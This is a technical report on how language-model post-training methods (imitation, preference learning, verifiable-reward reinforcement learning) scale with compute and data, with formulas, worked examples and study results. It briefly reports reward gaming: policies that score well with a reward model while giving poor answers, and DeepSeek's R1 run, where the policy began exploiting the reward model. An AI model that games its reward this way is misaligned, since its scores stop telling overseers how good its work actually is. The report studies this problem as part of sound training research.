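# Which post-training methods keep improving with more investment: verifiable rewards, preference data, data quality and multi-turn reinforcement learning

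## How models are trained after pretraining

A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it.

Post-training is all the training that developers do after pretraining. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) sorts it into three methods. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses records of which of two answers a person or another model judged better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems and earns a reward when an attempt passes a check, such as a software test or a comparison with the correct final answer.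 Most laboratories use all three on the same model, often in several rounds.

### Imitating examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works the same way as pretraining but uses better text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of the answer more probable. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for this step when it trained InstructGPT, its first widely known post-trained model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Tülu 3*, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about 939,000 prompts (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Contractors could hardly have written that many answers, and much of the new material came from other models. GPT-4o wrote solutions to synthetic mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python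 programs.

The usual objection to training by imitation is that the examples limit how good the model can become. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on its reasoning model, argues that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't outperform the people it copies or find approaches they wouldn't take.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this by using such comparisons, called preference data. Developers first use the data to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single numerical score for any prompt and answer.

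Nobody knows what the right score for an answer is. The data record only that a labeler chose one answer over another, so the training method assumes that the difference between two scores gives the log odds of the labeler's choice. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is then

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected answer a 1. The difference is 1, so the model assigns the labeler's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The loss is also nearly three times as steep in the second case, so training adjusts the scores more when the model ranks a pair wrongly than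 when it ranks the pair correctly. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking labelers to rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted labelers' choices with about 72% accuracy. A reward model is therefore an approximate measure of quality, fitted to rather noisy judgements.

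The last step of RLHF trains the language model with reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy. The policy produces an answer (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that needs several large models in memory at once.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It replaces each score r in the loss above with β log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. When Lambert and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same prompts, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one. The average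 scores were similar, with DPO slightly ahead. They had not tuned the reward model, and they thought that more compute or tuning might well have improved PPO's scores.

### Learning from checked outcomes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in the Tülu 3 work, replaces the reward model with a short program. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. The reward in Tülu 3 was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

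The most common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such algorithm has to compare an answer's score with an expected score, since a correct answer to an easy problem gives little information. PPO estimates the expected score with a second network, typically about as large as the policy, and trains the two together. GRPO avoids the second network by comparing each answer's score with the scores of the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

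Suppose a policy answers one prompt eight times, and two answers are right and get a reward of 1 while six are wrong and get 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean of 0.25, which is +0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. The original version of the method also divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Because all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, a mistake in the middle of a solution is reinforced if the final answer is right.

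| Right answers out of eight | Group mean | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to discourage |

The top and bottom rows show the cases where all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right. In both cases, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy has used compute to generate eight answers, but the prompt produces no change in its parameters.

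This is common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that it solves one time in twenty, two thirds of groups of eight are wasted. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured on a small Llama model, and calculated a waste rate of 44% at eight answers per prompt. At 64 answers, the rate was still 17%. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never in 64 attempts, and a larger group helps little with those.

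The waste also grows during training, as the policy learns to solve more of its problems. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards unanimous groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to a recipe that already had several other improvements raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, from 42% to 50%. So RLVR uses up problems that the current policy solves only some of the time.

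Everything so far has involved one prompt and one answer. The same updates apply in multi-turn reinforcement learning, where a rollout alternates many times between the model's actions and responses from an environment, such as a terminal or a web browser.

### The charge for drifting

Left alone, reinforcement learning will move the policy anywhere that pays. Most recipes therefore subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The policy then maximises

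reward − β log(π / π_ref),

with π and π_ref as in DPO. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and hence the name KL penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.05 the charge is about 0.12.

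There is a strong case for the penalty when the reward is learned. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves too far from those answers can get high scores for poor ones. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate this problem, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

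The case for a KL penalty is weaker when a checker supplies the reward, and developers have loosened the penalty or dropped it. DeepSeek set its coefficient to 0.001 for R1 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. But even with a correct checker, training can erode skills that the checker doesn't test. Lambert and colleagues found that runs that drifted further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across their benchmarks, even though the reward came from a verifier.

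### Counting successes: pass@k

One measure comes up throughout this literature. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave the usual way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. Draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

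pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The eight answers from the GRPO example will do again. There are 70 ways to choose four of them, and 15 of those contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%, while pass@1 is 25%. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, gives 68%, and Chen and colleagues showed that it comes out too low on average. The formula also requires that the attempts be independent samples for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) accuses some later users of ignoring.

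Pass@1 measures how often a model's single answer is correct, which is what matters to a person who asks a question once. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k answers is correct. For large k, it is closer to a measure of what the model can solve at all, given some way to pick out the correct answers. Reinforcement learning can raise one of these measures without raising the other.

### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

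InstructGPT set the pattern in March 2022 with a sequence of SFT, reward model training and PPO. Labelers preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

By 2024 post-training recipes had grown longer, but the role of reinforcement learning had not grown. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes six rounds of post-training for Meta's Llama 3. In each round, a reward model filtered sampled answers, SFT trained the model on the remaining ones, and DPO followed. The reward model was never used for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, in November 2024, used SFT, then DPO on roughly 350,000 comparisons, then RLVR on about 30,000 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score was 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. At 70 billion parameters, RLVR added nothing to the average.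 Based on these results, one could reasonably have considered RLVR a minor final step.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published two months later, skipped SFT and trained a base model using GRPO with rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Three differences help reconcile this gain with Tülu 3's result. Tülu 3's average covers knowledge, safety and chat as well as mathematics, and DeepSeek started from a far larger model. DeepSeek also trained on far more rollouts, about 5.3 million at 512 per step, while the settings for Tülu 3 list 100,000.

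The model from that run, R1-Zero, mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so the released R1 was trained in four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because the policy began to exploit the reward model when they were used for longer.

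In 2026 several developers, beginning with Xiaomi with MiMo-V2-Flash, trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other domains, then merged them into one model by multi-teacher distillation. In this method, a student model learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on its own rollouts. Other developers, including Microsoft, have stayed closer to the R1 pattern.

Spending has also shifted toward post-training, which was once a modest addition to pretraining. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now uses more compute, on balance, than pretraining. Besides compute, developers have to pay for example answers, comparisons between answers, or problems with reliable checkers. This report examines which of these investments keep improving models as spending grows.

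## What it means for a training method to scale

A training method scales if models trained with it keep getting better as developers put more into it. Testing that claim requires specifying which input grows, which measure improves, and over what range.

### Inputs and measures

The input is usually compute. Researchers count it in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour), in floating-point operations or FLOPs (single steps of arithmetic), or in training steps, and the choice of unit affects the measured gain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its answers grew longer during training, so later steps took more compute than early ones. On AIME 2024, the fitted gain was about 18 points for ten times as many steps, but about 13 points for ten times as many GPU-hours.

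"More data" can also mean either more distinct problems or more passes through the same ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the problems were repeated. Training on a small set of problems 25 times worked about as well as training on a large set once. At 100 repetitions the model overfitted, learning the training problems at the expense of its performance on new ones.

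Developers can also start from a larger model or train on more kinds of task. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, the model scored 46% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam after 200 steps, compared with 33% without the coding problems.

A rise in training reward is the weakest evidence of improvement, because the policy was trained on those problems. Held-out problems of the same kind are a better test, and other kinds of task are a harder one. When Meta announced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it plotted pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, and both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A separate plot showed accuracy rising on held-out tasks. Without that second plot, a reader could not have ruled out that the gains were mostly limited to the training problems.

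Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics, and the models kept improving on mathematics tests outside the training set, from school exercises to AIME. They barely improved at programming or science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. In this experiment, reinforcement learning scaled for mathematics but hardly at all for reasoning in general.

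### Continued, cheap and predictable improvement

A method can keep improving a model even after the compute for further gains becomes too expensive for any developer. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score. If training starts at 1,000 GPU-hours, the first ten-point gain takes another 9,000 GPU-hours, the second takes 90,000 more, and the third takes 900,000 more.

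Predictability is a separate property. A developer who can forecast a large run from a small one knows whether the large run is worth paying for, even if the forecast is that scores will level off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to forecast the rest. The run followed the curve to 100,000 GPU-hours, flattening near a pass rate of 0.65 on held-out problems.

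A method can also keep improving when results at small budgets are a poor guide to results at larger ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play two video games. In one of them, Craftax, a line fitted to the average game score at small budgets predicted the score at a budget ten times larger very poorly. The agents still kept improving and set a record for the game.

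For language models, most tests of such forecasts extend only slightly beyond the compute used to fit them. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used twice the fitted compute, and Cheng and colleagues' fits were also reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, at least in mathematics. Such forecasts may still fail at much larger budgets, such as a hundred times the fitted compute.

### Three curve shapes

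Researchers mostly use one of three curves to describe how performance changes with compute. In each, C is the compute used and R(C) is the resulting score, such as the share of problems solved.

A **power law** has the form

R(C) = A − D / C^B.

Here A is the score that the curve approaches, D sets the size of the remaining gap, and B sets how fast the gap closes. If B is 0.5, four times the compute halves the gap. Power laws describe pretraining well, and Tan and colleagues used one for reinforcement learning. They fitted a straight line to the failure rate, 1 − R, with both axes logarithmic. Their line has no floor, so it implies that the failure rate would fall towards zero given enough compute. The line gets steeper as the number of parameters grows, but its steepness approaches a limit, and they saw the gains in steepness diminish beyond 32 billion parameters.

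A **log-linear** curve has the form

R(C) = R_ref + S × log10(C / C_ref),

where R_ref is the score at some reference amount of compute C_ref, and S is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. This is the shape in Meta's plot. It has no ceiling at all, so it can't be right indefinitely for a score that stops at 100%.

The **sigmoid**, which Khatri and colleagues use, has the form

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

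R0 is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling, so A − R0 is the most that training can add. The rest of the formula gives the fraction of that gain achieved at compute C. With very little compute, Cmid/C is very large and the fraction is near 0. When C equals Cmid, the fraction is one half, whatever the value of B. As compute grows further, the fraction approaches 1.

The exponent B determines how suddenly a run improves. If B is 1, the run needs 81 times as much compute to reach 90% of its gain as to reach 10%. If B is 2, it needs nine times as much.

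These curves are closely related. Khatri and colleagues show that far above Cmid, the sigmoid becomes a power law with the same A and B. Near its middle, the sigmoid resembles a log-linear curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the log-linear form as a first-order approximation to the sigmoid near its middle. They trained chess-playing language models under fixed compute budgets, and most runs stopped long before any plateau, so they could not estimate a ceiling reliably.

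The choice of curve can greatly change the predicted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted both a power law and a sigmoid to their longest run, using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything, while the sigmoid gave 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. When they dropped the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74 and the sigmoid's stayed the same.

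### Ceiling and efficiency

In the sigmoid, A describes how good the model can get with a given recipe, while B and Cmid describe how quickly it gets there. A change to the recipe can raise the level the model eventually reaches but slow its progress, or do the reverse.

Two imaginary recipes both start from a score of 0.2, with B equal to 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 0.7 and reaches its midpoint at 10,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the quick recipe leads by 0.40 to 0.28. Their scores are equal at 30,000, and by 200,000 the slow recipe leads by 0.68 to 0.60. Anyone who chose between them at 2,000 GPU-hours would have picked the recipe that scores lower with more compute.

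Real runs show the same trade-off. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on their model's answers from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens, Cmid rose from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. They recommend choosing the recipe with the higher ceiling and improving its efficiency afterwards. That is sensible for a laboratory with a very large budget, but a developer with only 5,000 GPU-hours may reasonably prefer the quicker recipe.

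A fitted ceiling is also an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times and put the uncertainty in the ceiling, A, at about 0.02, but their runs were long enough for scores to level off. The estimate is much less certain for shorter runs. For one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the fitted ceiling on a programming test was 0.485 when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 when it was measured in steps, even though both fits used the same scores. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such values as long-run limits.

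### Why half a sigmoid looks like a straight line

A developer could easily miss a plateau, as an illustrative example with R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 2,000 GPU-hours shows. The last column of the table follows the tangent to the sigmoid at its midpoint, a straight line that rises by 0.23 with each tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
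| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 200,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.60 | 1.09 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the two columns agree to two decimal places. Ordinary noise in the scores would hide any difference, so a developer with only these data could not tell which curve the run was on. At 20,000 GPU-hours the line is seven points too high, and at 200,000 it is 26 points too high. At two million it predicts that the model will solve 109% of the problems, which is impossible.

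Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in real data. Their log-linear and sigmoid curves both fit the data very well and were often nearly indistinguishable over the range of compute used for fitting. The curves separated only when training went further. So a straight line on a logarithmic plot is good evidence that a method has worked up to the last point measured, but weak evidence about what the next tenfold increase in compute will do.

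### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A bounded score has to flatten eventually, even if the model's ability keeps growing at the same pace. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of solving a typical problem by ten, a model that starts at even odds goes from 50% to 91%, then 99%, then 99.9%. Its gains shrink from 41 percentage points to 8 and then to less than 1. This curve is a sigmoid with R0 = 0, A = 1 and B = 1.

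Shen and colleagues ran into this problem with their easy chess puzzles. The stronger models had little left to gain on them, so their fitted slopes were too low. For the main analysis, the researchers used only puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

A plateau well below 100% may also be caused by the test. If 60% of the problems were school problems and 40% were research problems, a steadily improving model would climb to about 60%, stay there for a long time, and climb again once it could solve some of the research problems. A sigmoid fitted to the first climb would have a ceiling of about 0.6 because of the mix of problems, not the training method.

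Using a measure with no maximum can avoid this difficulty. Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. They had every agent play the same 1,024 game levels, counted the agent with the higher score on each level as the winner, and computed ratings from the win rates. The ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A line fitted to budgets of up to 10^17 FLOPs predicted performance at ten times that compute to within about six percentage points of win rate. At a hundred times that compute, it overestimated ratings by about 80 points in both games, or roughly 11 percentage points of win rate.

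That forecast reaches much further than the roughly twofold forecasts that Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested on language models, and it was fairly accurate. But Elo ratings only rank agents against one another. They don't measure what share of real tasks a model can do, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

### Why small tests mislead

Most researchers can only afford to compare training methods on small models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested whether the results of such comparisons hold for larger models. The study used the same code for about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, which took about 235 GPU-hours in total. About 55 of the runs compared eight methods on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Another 100 compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and no variant was significantly better than the original.

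The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. IPO, KTO and SimPO in the table are methods related to DPO that use different losses. SimPO, for example, does not use a reference model. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring extracts a number from the model's response, whatever its format.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
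|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, SimPO rises from last place at the smaller model size to first at the larger one, while SFT falls from best to worst of the five methods tested at both sizes. Li calls this a complete inversion, which is nearly right, except that IPO beats KTO at both sizes. GRPO, the only reinforcement learning method in the table, won at 1.5 billion parameters. Li did not run it on the larger models because each run needed two GPUs, so the study can't show whether it would have stayed ahead.

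Li attributes the inversion to model size. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters, is a possible confounder because the 7-billion-parameter runs used it. It is an unlikely cause, since Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways and found little difference, but nobody trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Answer format accounts for much of the change. With flexible scoring, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO comes fourth. But flexible scoring gave SimPO a lower score than strict scoring did, probably because it sometimes picked up a wrong number that the model wrote after its answer. If we take the higher of each method's two scores, SimPO and DPO are less than a point apart, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.5.

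SFT still drops from first to last of the five under either rule, so some of the inversion is probably real. Its size is uncertain because a software bug made repeated runs identical, and Li reran only the smaller models after fixing it. Most of the 7-billion-parameter results therefore amount to one run each.

The choice of test matters as much as the size of the model. Five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems. A researcher who had used only MATH would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference.

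More compute can also change which model size is best. Tan and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early in training at equal compute, because a smaller model gets more training steps. In the game Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that the larger network was ahead at 10^14 FLOPs, behind at 3 × 10^14, and ahead again at 10^15. They suspect that the agents were giving up fighting, which they had already learned, to explore a dungeon, which earns more reward. Swapping one skill for another requires little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game. A developer who had tested only at 3 × 10^14 FLOPs would have chosen the smaller network for a larger run and got a worse agent.

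## Preference data: what each further comparison adds

Researchers have not settled how many comparisons a reward model needs. One view is that preference data helps up to a threshold and adds little after it. That threshold could be the minimum a reward model needs to learn much at all, the number of comparisons at which its accuracy stops rising, or the point where a more accurate reward model no longer produces a better policy.

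Reward models need few comparisons to start learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved with more. But a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, and the reward models that were more accurate on a fixed test often produced worse policies. Most of the disagreement is about when accuracy stops rising as comparisons are added.

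### The case for ten thousand comparisons

The best evidence that gains level off early comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. Adding more data from the same dataset often left the score unchanged and sometimes lowered it. They concluded that about 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, can be enough.

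The choice of dataset mattered more than the number of comparisons. SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, gave the best safety scores at every size, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF gave the best reasoning scores. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

But accuracy kept rising when Shen, Sharma and Qin tested each reward model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset. SafeRLHF showed the largest gains, averaging between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling than smaller ones. The figure of 10,000 therefore applies to transfer. From a small sample of safety comparisons, a reward model can learn most of what the full set would teach it about chat, but it can still learn much more about safety from the rest.

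RewardBench may also be a poor measure of improvement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in RewardBench scores from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with better scores on newer benchmarks. If RewardBench scores can rise without gains on other tests, they could also stay flat while a reward model improves at something else.

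### Two older findings

Shen, Sharma and Qin cite two earlier results that seem to contradict each other. They say that one found a gain of about 1.1 points of accuracy with each doubling of the data up to 65,000 comparisons, while the other found that accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million. Both descriptions differ slightly from the original papers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. They varied the data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the data added about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size added about 1.8. The gains had not stopped at the largest amount of data they tested, which was nearly all of their 64,832 comparisons.

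The second result is from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models. The total of 2,919,326 comparisons includes seven public datasets, one of which has over a million. Meta's own labelers supplied 1,418,091, in 14 weekly batches. The curve that had not yet flattened follows those batches, so it is evidence of continuing gains at about 1.4 million comparisons, which is still more than twenty times the size of OpenAI's dataset.

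Once corrected, both findings are consistent with a log-linear curve. The table extends OpenAI's rate beyond the data used to estimate it.

| Comparisons | Points gained since 65,000 | Extra comparisons for the last 1.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 1.1 | 65,000 |
| 260,000 | 2.2 | 130,000 |
| 520,000 | 3.3 | 260,000 |
| 1,040,000 | 4.4 | 520,000 |
| 2,080,000 | 5.5 | 1,040,000 |

A developer would need about 2.1 million comparisons to gain 5.5 more points. The last 1.1 points would take sixteen times as many new comparisons as the first 1.1, an increase in labeling cost that looks much like a threshold to whoever is paying.

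The constant rate is extrapolated from three doublings on one task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides some support, reporting a roughly log-linear trend at Anthropic with about 140,000 comparisons of chat answers. The paper also reports that the trend is messier for some kinds of data, including OpenAI's summaries.

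### How disagreement limits accuracy

The gains in the table can't continue forever. When labelers disagree with one another, no reward model can predict all their choices.

Agreement rates give a rough idea of where the limit lies. Suppose that labelers are interchangeable and judge independently, and that a share q of them would choose the more popular answer in a given pair. The best possible prediction is the popular answer, which is right with probability q. Two labelers agree with probability

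q² + (1 − q)².

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult, each labeler would choose the majority's preferred response about 84% of the time, and a perfect predictor would match 84% of labels. But labelers would agree just as often if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect predictor would then be right on the 46% and on half of the other 54%, or 73% in total. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a limit between 73% and 84%. The InstructGPT reward models, at 72%, may have been anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below their limit.

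Meta's data suggest that some pairs of answers are much harder to rank than others. Its labelers recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and the reward models were more accurate when the difference was larger.

| Labeler's rating of the chosen answer | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
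| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

The models did little better than chance on the near-ties. Even a million more comparisons probably wouldn't change that if the labelers were unsure.

Better labeling can raise the limit. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions and monitored their work, and the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, and the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time. The tasks were different, so training doesn't explain the whole gap.

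The limit applies to measured accuracy, and a reward model may keep learning after reaching it. Random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over many comparisons. On about 320 test pairs, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from crowdworkers' choices. More comparisons don't remove errors that labelers share. Crowdworkers at Anthropic often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and more comparisons of that kind would only strengthen that preference in a reward model.

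Shen, Sharma and Qin tested the effect of random errors by reversing labels. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, which the researchers describe as very robust. I read the figures less generously, because guessing is right 50% of the time.

When a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, it keeps 90% of its original accuracy, but its advantage over random guessing (50%) shrinks by more than a third, from 20 percentage points to 13.

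### Repeated prompts and stale answers

The number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much new information they contain. In *Tülu 3*'s experiments, DPO gave better models as the number of different prompts grew, but adding more pairs of answers to the same 64,000 prompts brought no significant gain. New prompts also worked better than ones the model had already seen during SFT. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that new prompts helped reward models more than new answers did. Repeating the same comparisons is even less useful. Gao and colleagues saw no change from four passes through a dataset, whereas four times as much data helped substantially.

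Comparisons also go out of date as training changes the policy's answers. Meta's researchers warn in *Llama 2* that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when this happens. They therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training.

Those fresh comparisons were also harder to label. As the chat model improved, labelers more often saw two good answers, and the share of near-ties in Meta's data rose sharply. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers had high scores. They suggest this is because good answers are harder to tell apart and the training data contained few of them. A developer therefore has to keep buying comparisons just to maintain a reward model's accuracy on the current policy.

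Some of the rise in Meta's curve may have come from having newer comparisons, not only from having more of them. Meta held out 1,000 test comparisons from every batch, so a reward model trained only on the early batches would have been tested on answers from later chat models, which its training data didn't include.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Labelers are too expensive for anyone to test these trends much further with purpose-made data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They paired answers to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave about 15 million comparisons, on which they trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

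They measured the loss on three kinds of test. Adversarial tests include well-written answers that contain a factual error or miss the point. Objective tests pair right and wrong answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. In subjective tests, chat users, trained annotators or GPT-4 chose the answer they preferred.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
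| Adversarial | improves with data | improves with data | improves with data |
| Objective | no improvement | slight gains on two tests, losses on harder ones | improves with data |
| Subjective | flat or worse | flat or worse | flat or worse |

A large reward model was still getting better at spotting errors after millions of comparisons, but its predictions of people's general preferences stopped improving early.

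Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the model got 82% of forum pairs right when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly as the model relied less on length. Chat users and GPT-4 may favor length and formatting, so a reward model that learns to ignore both could agree with their preferences less often.

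That explanation is incomplete. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally moved ahead of the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't help. The correction barely changed the results for the trained annotators' comparisons, which hadn't improved either. Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

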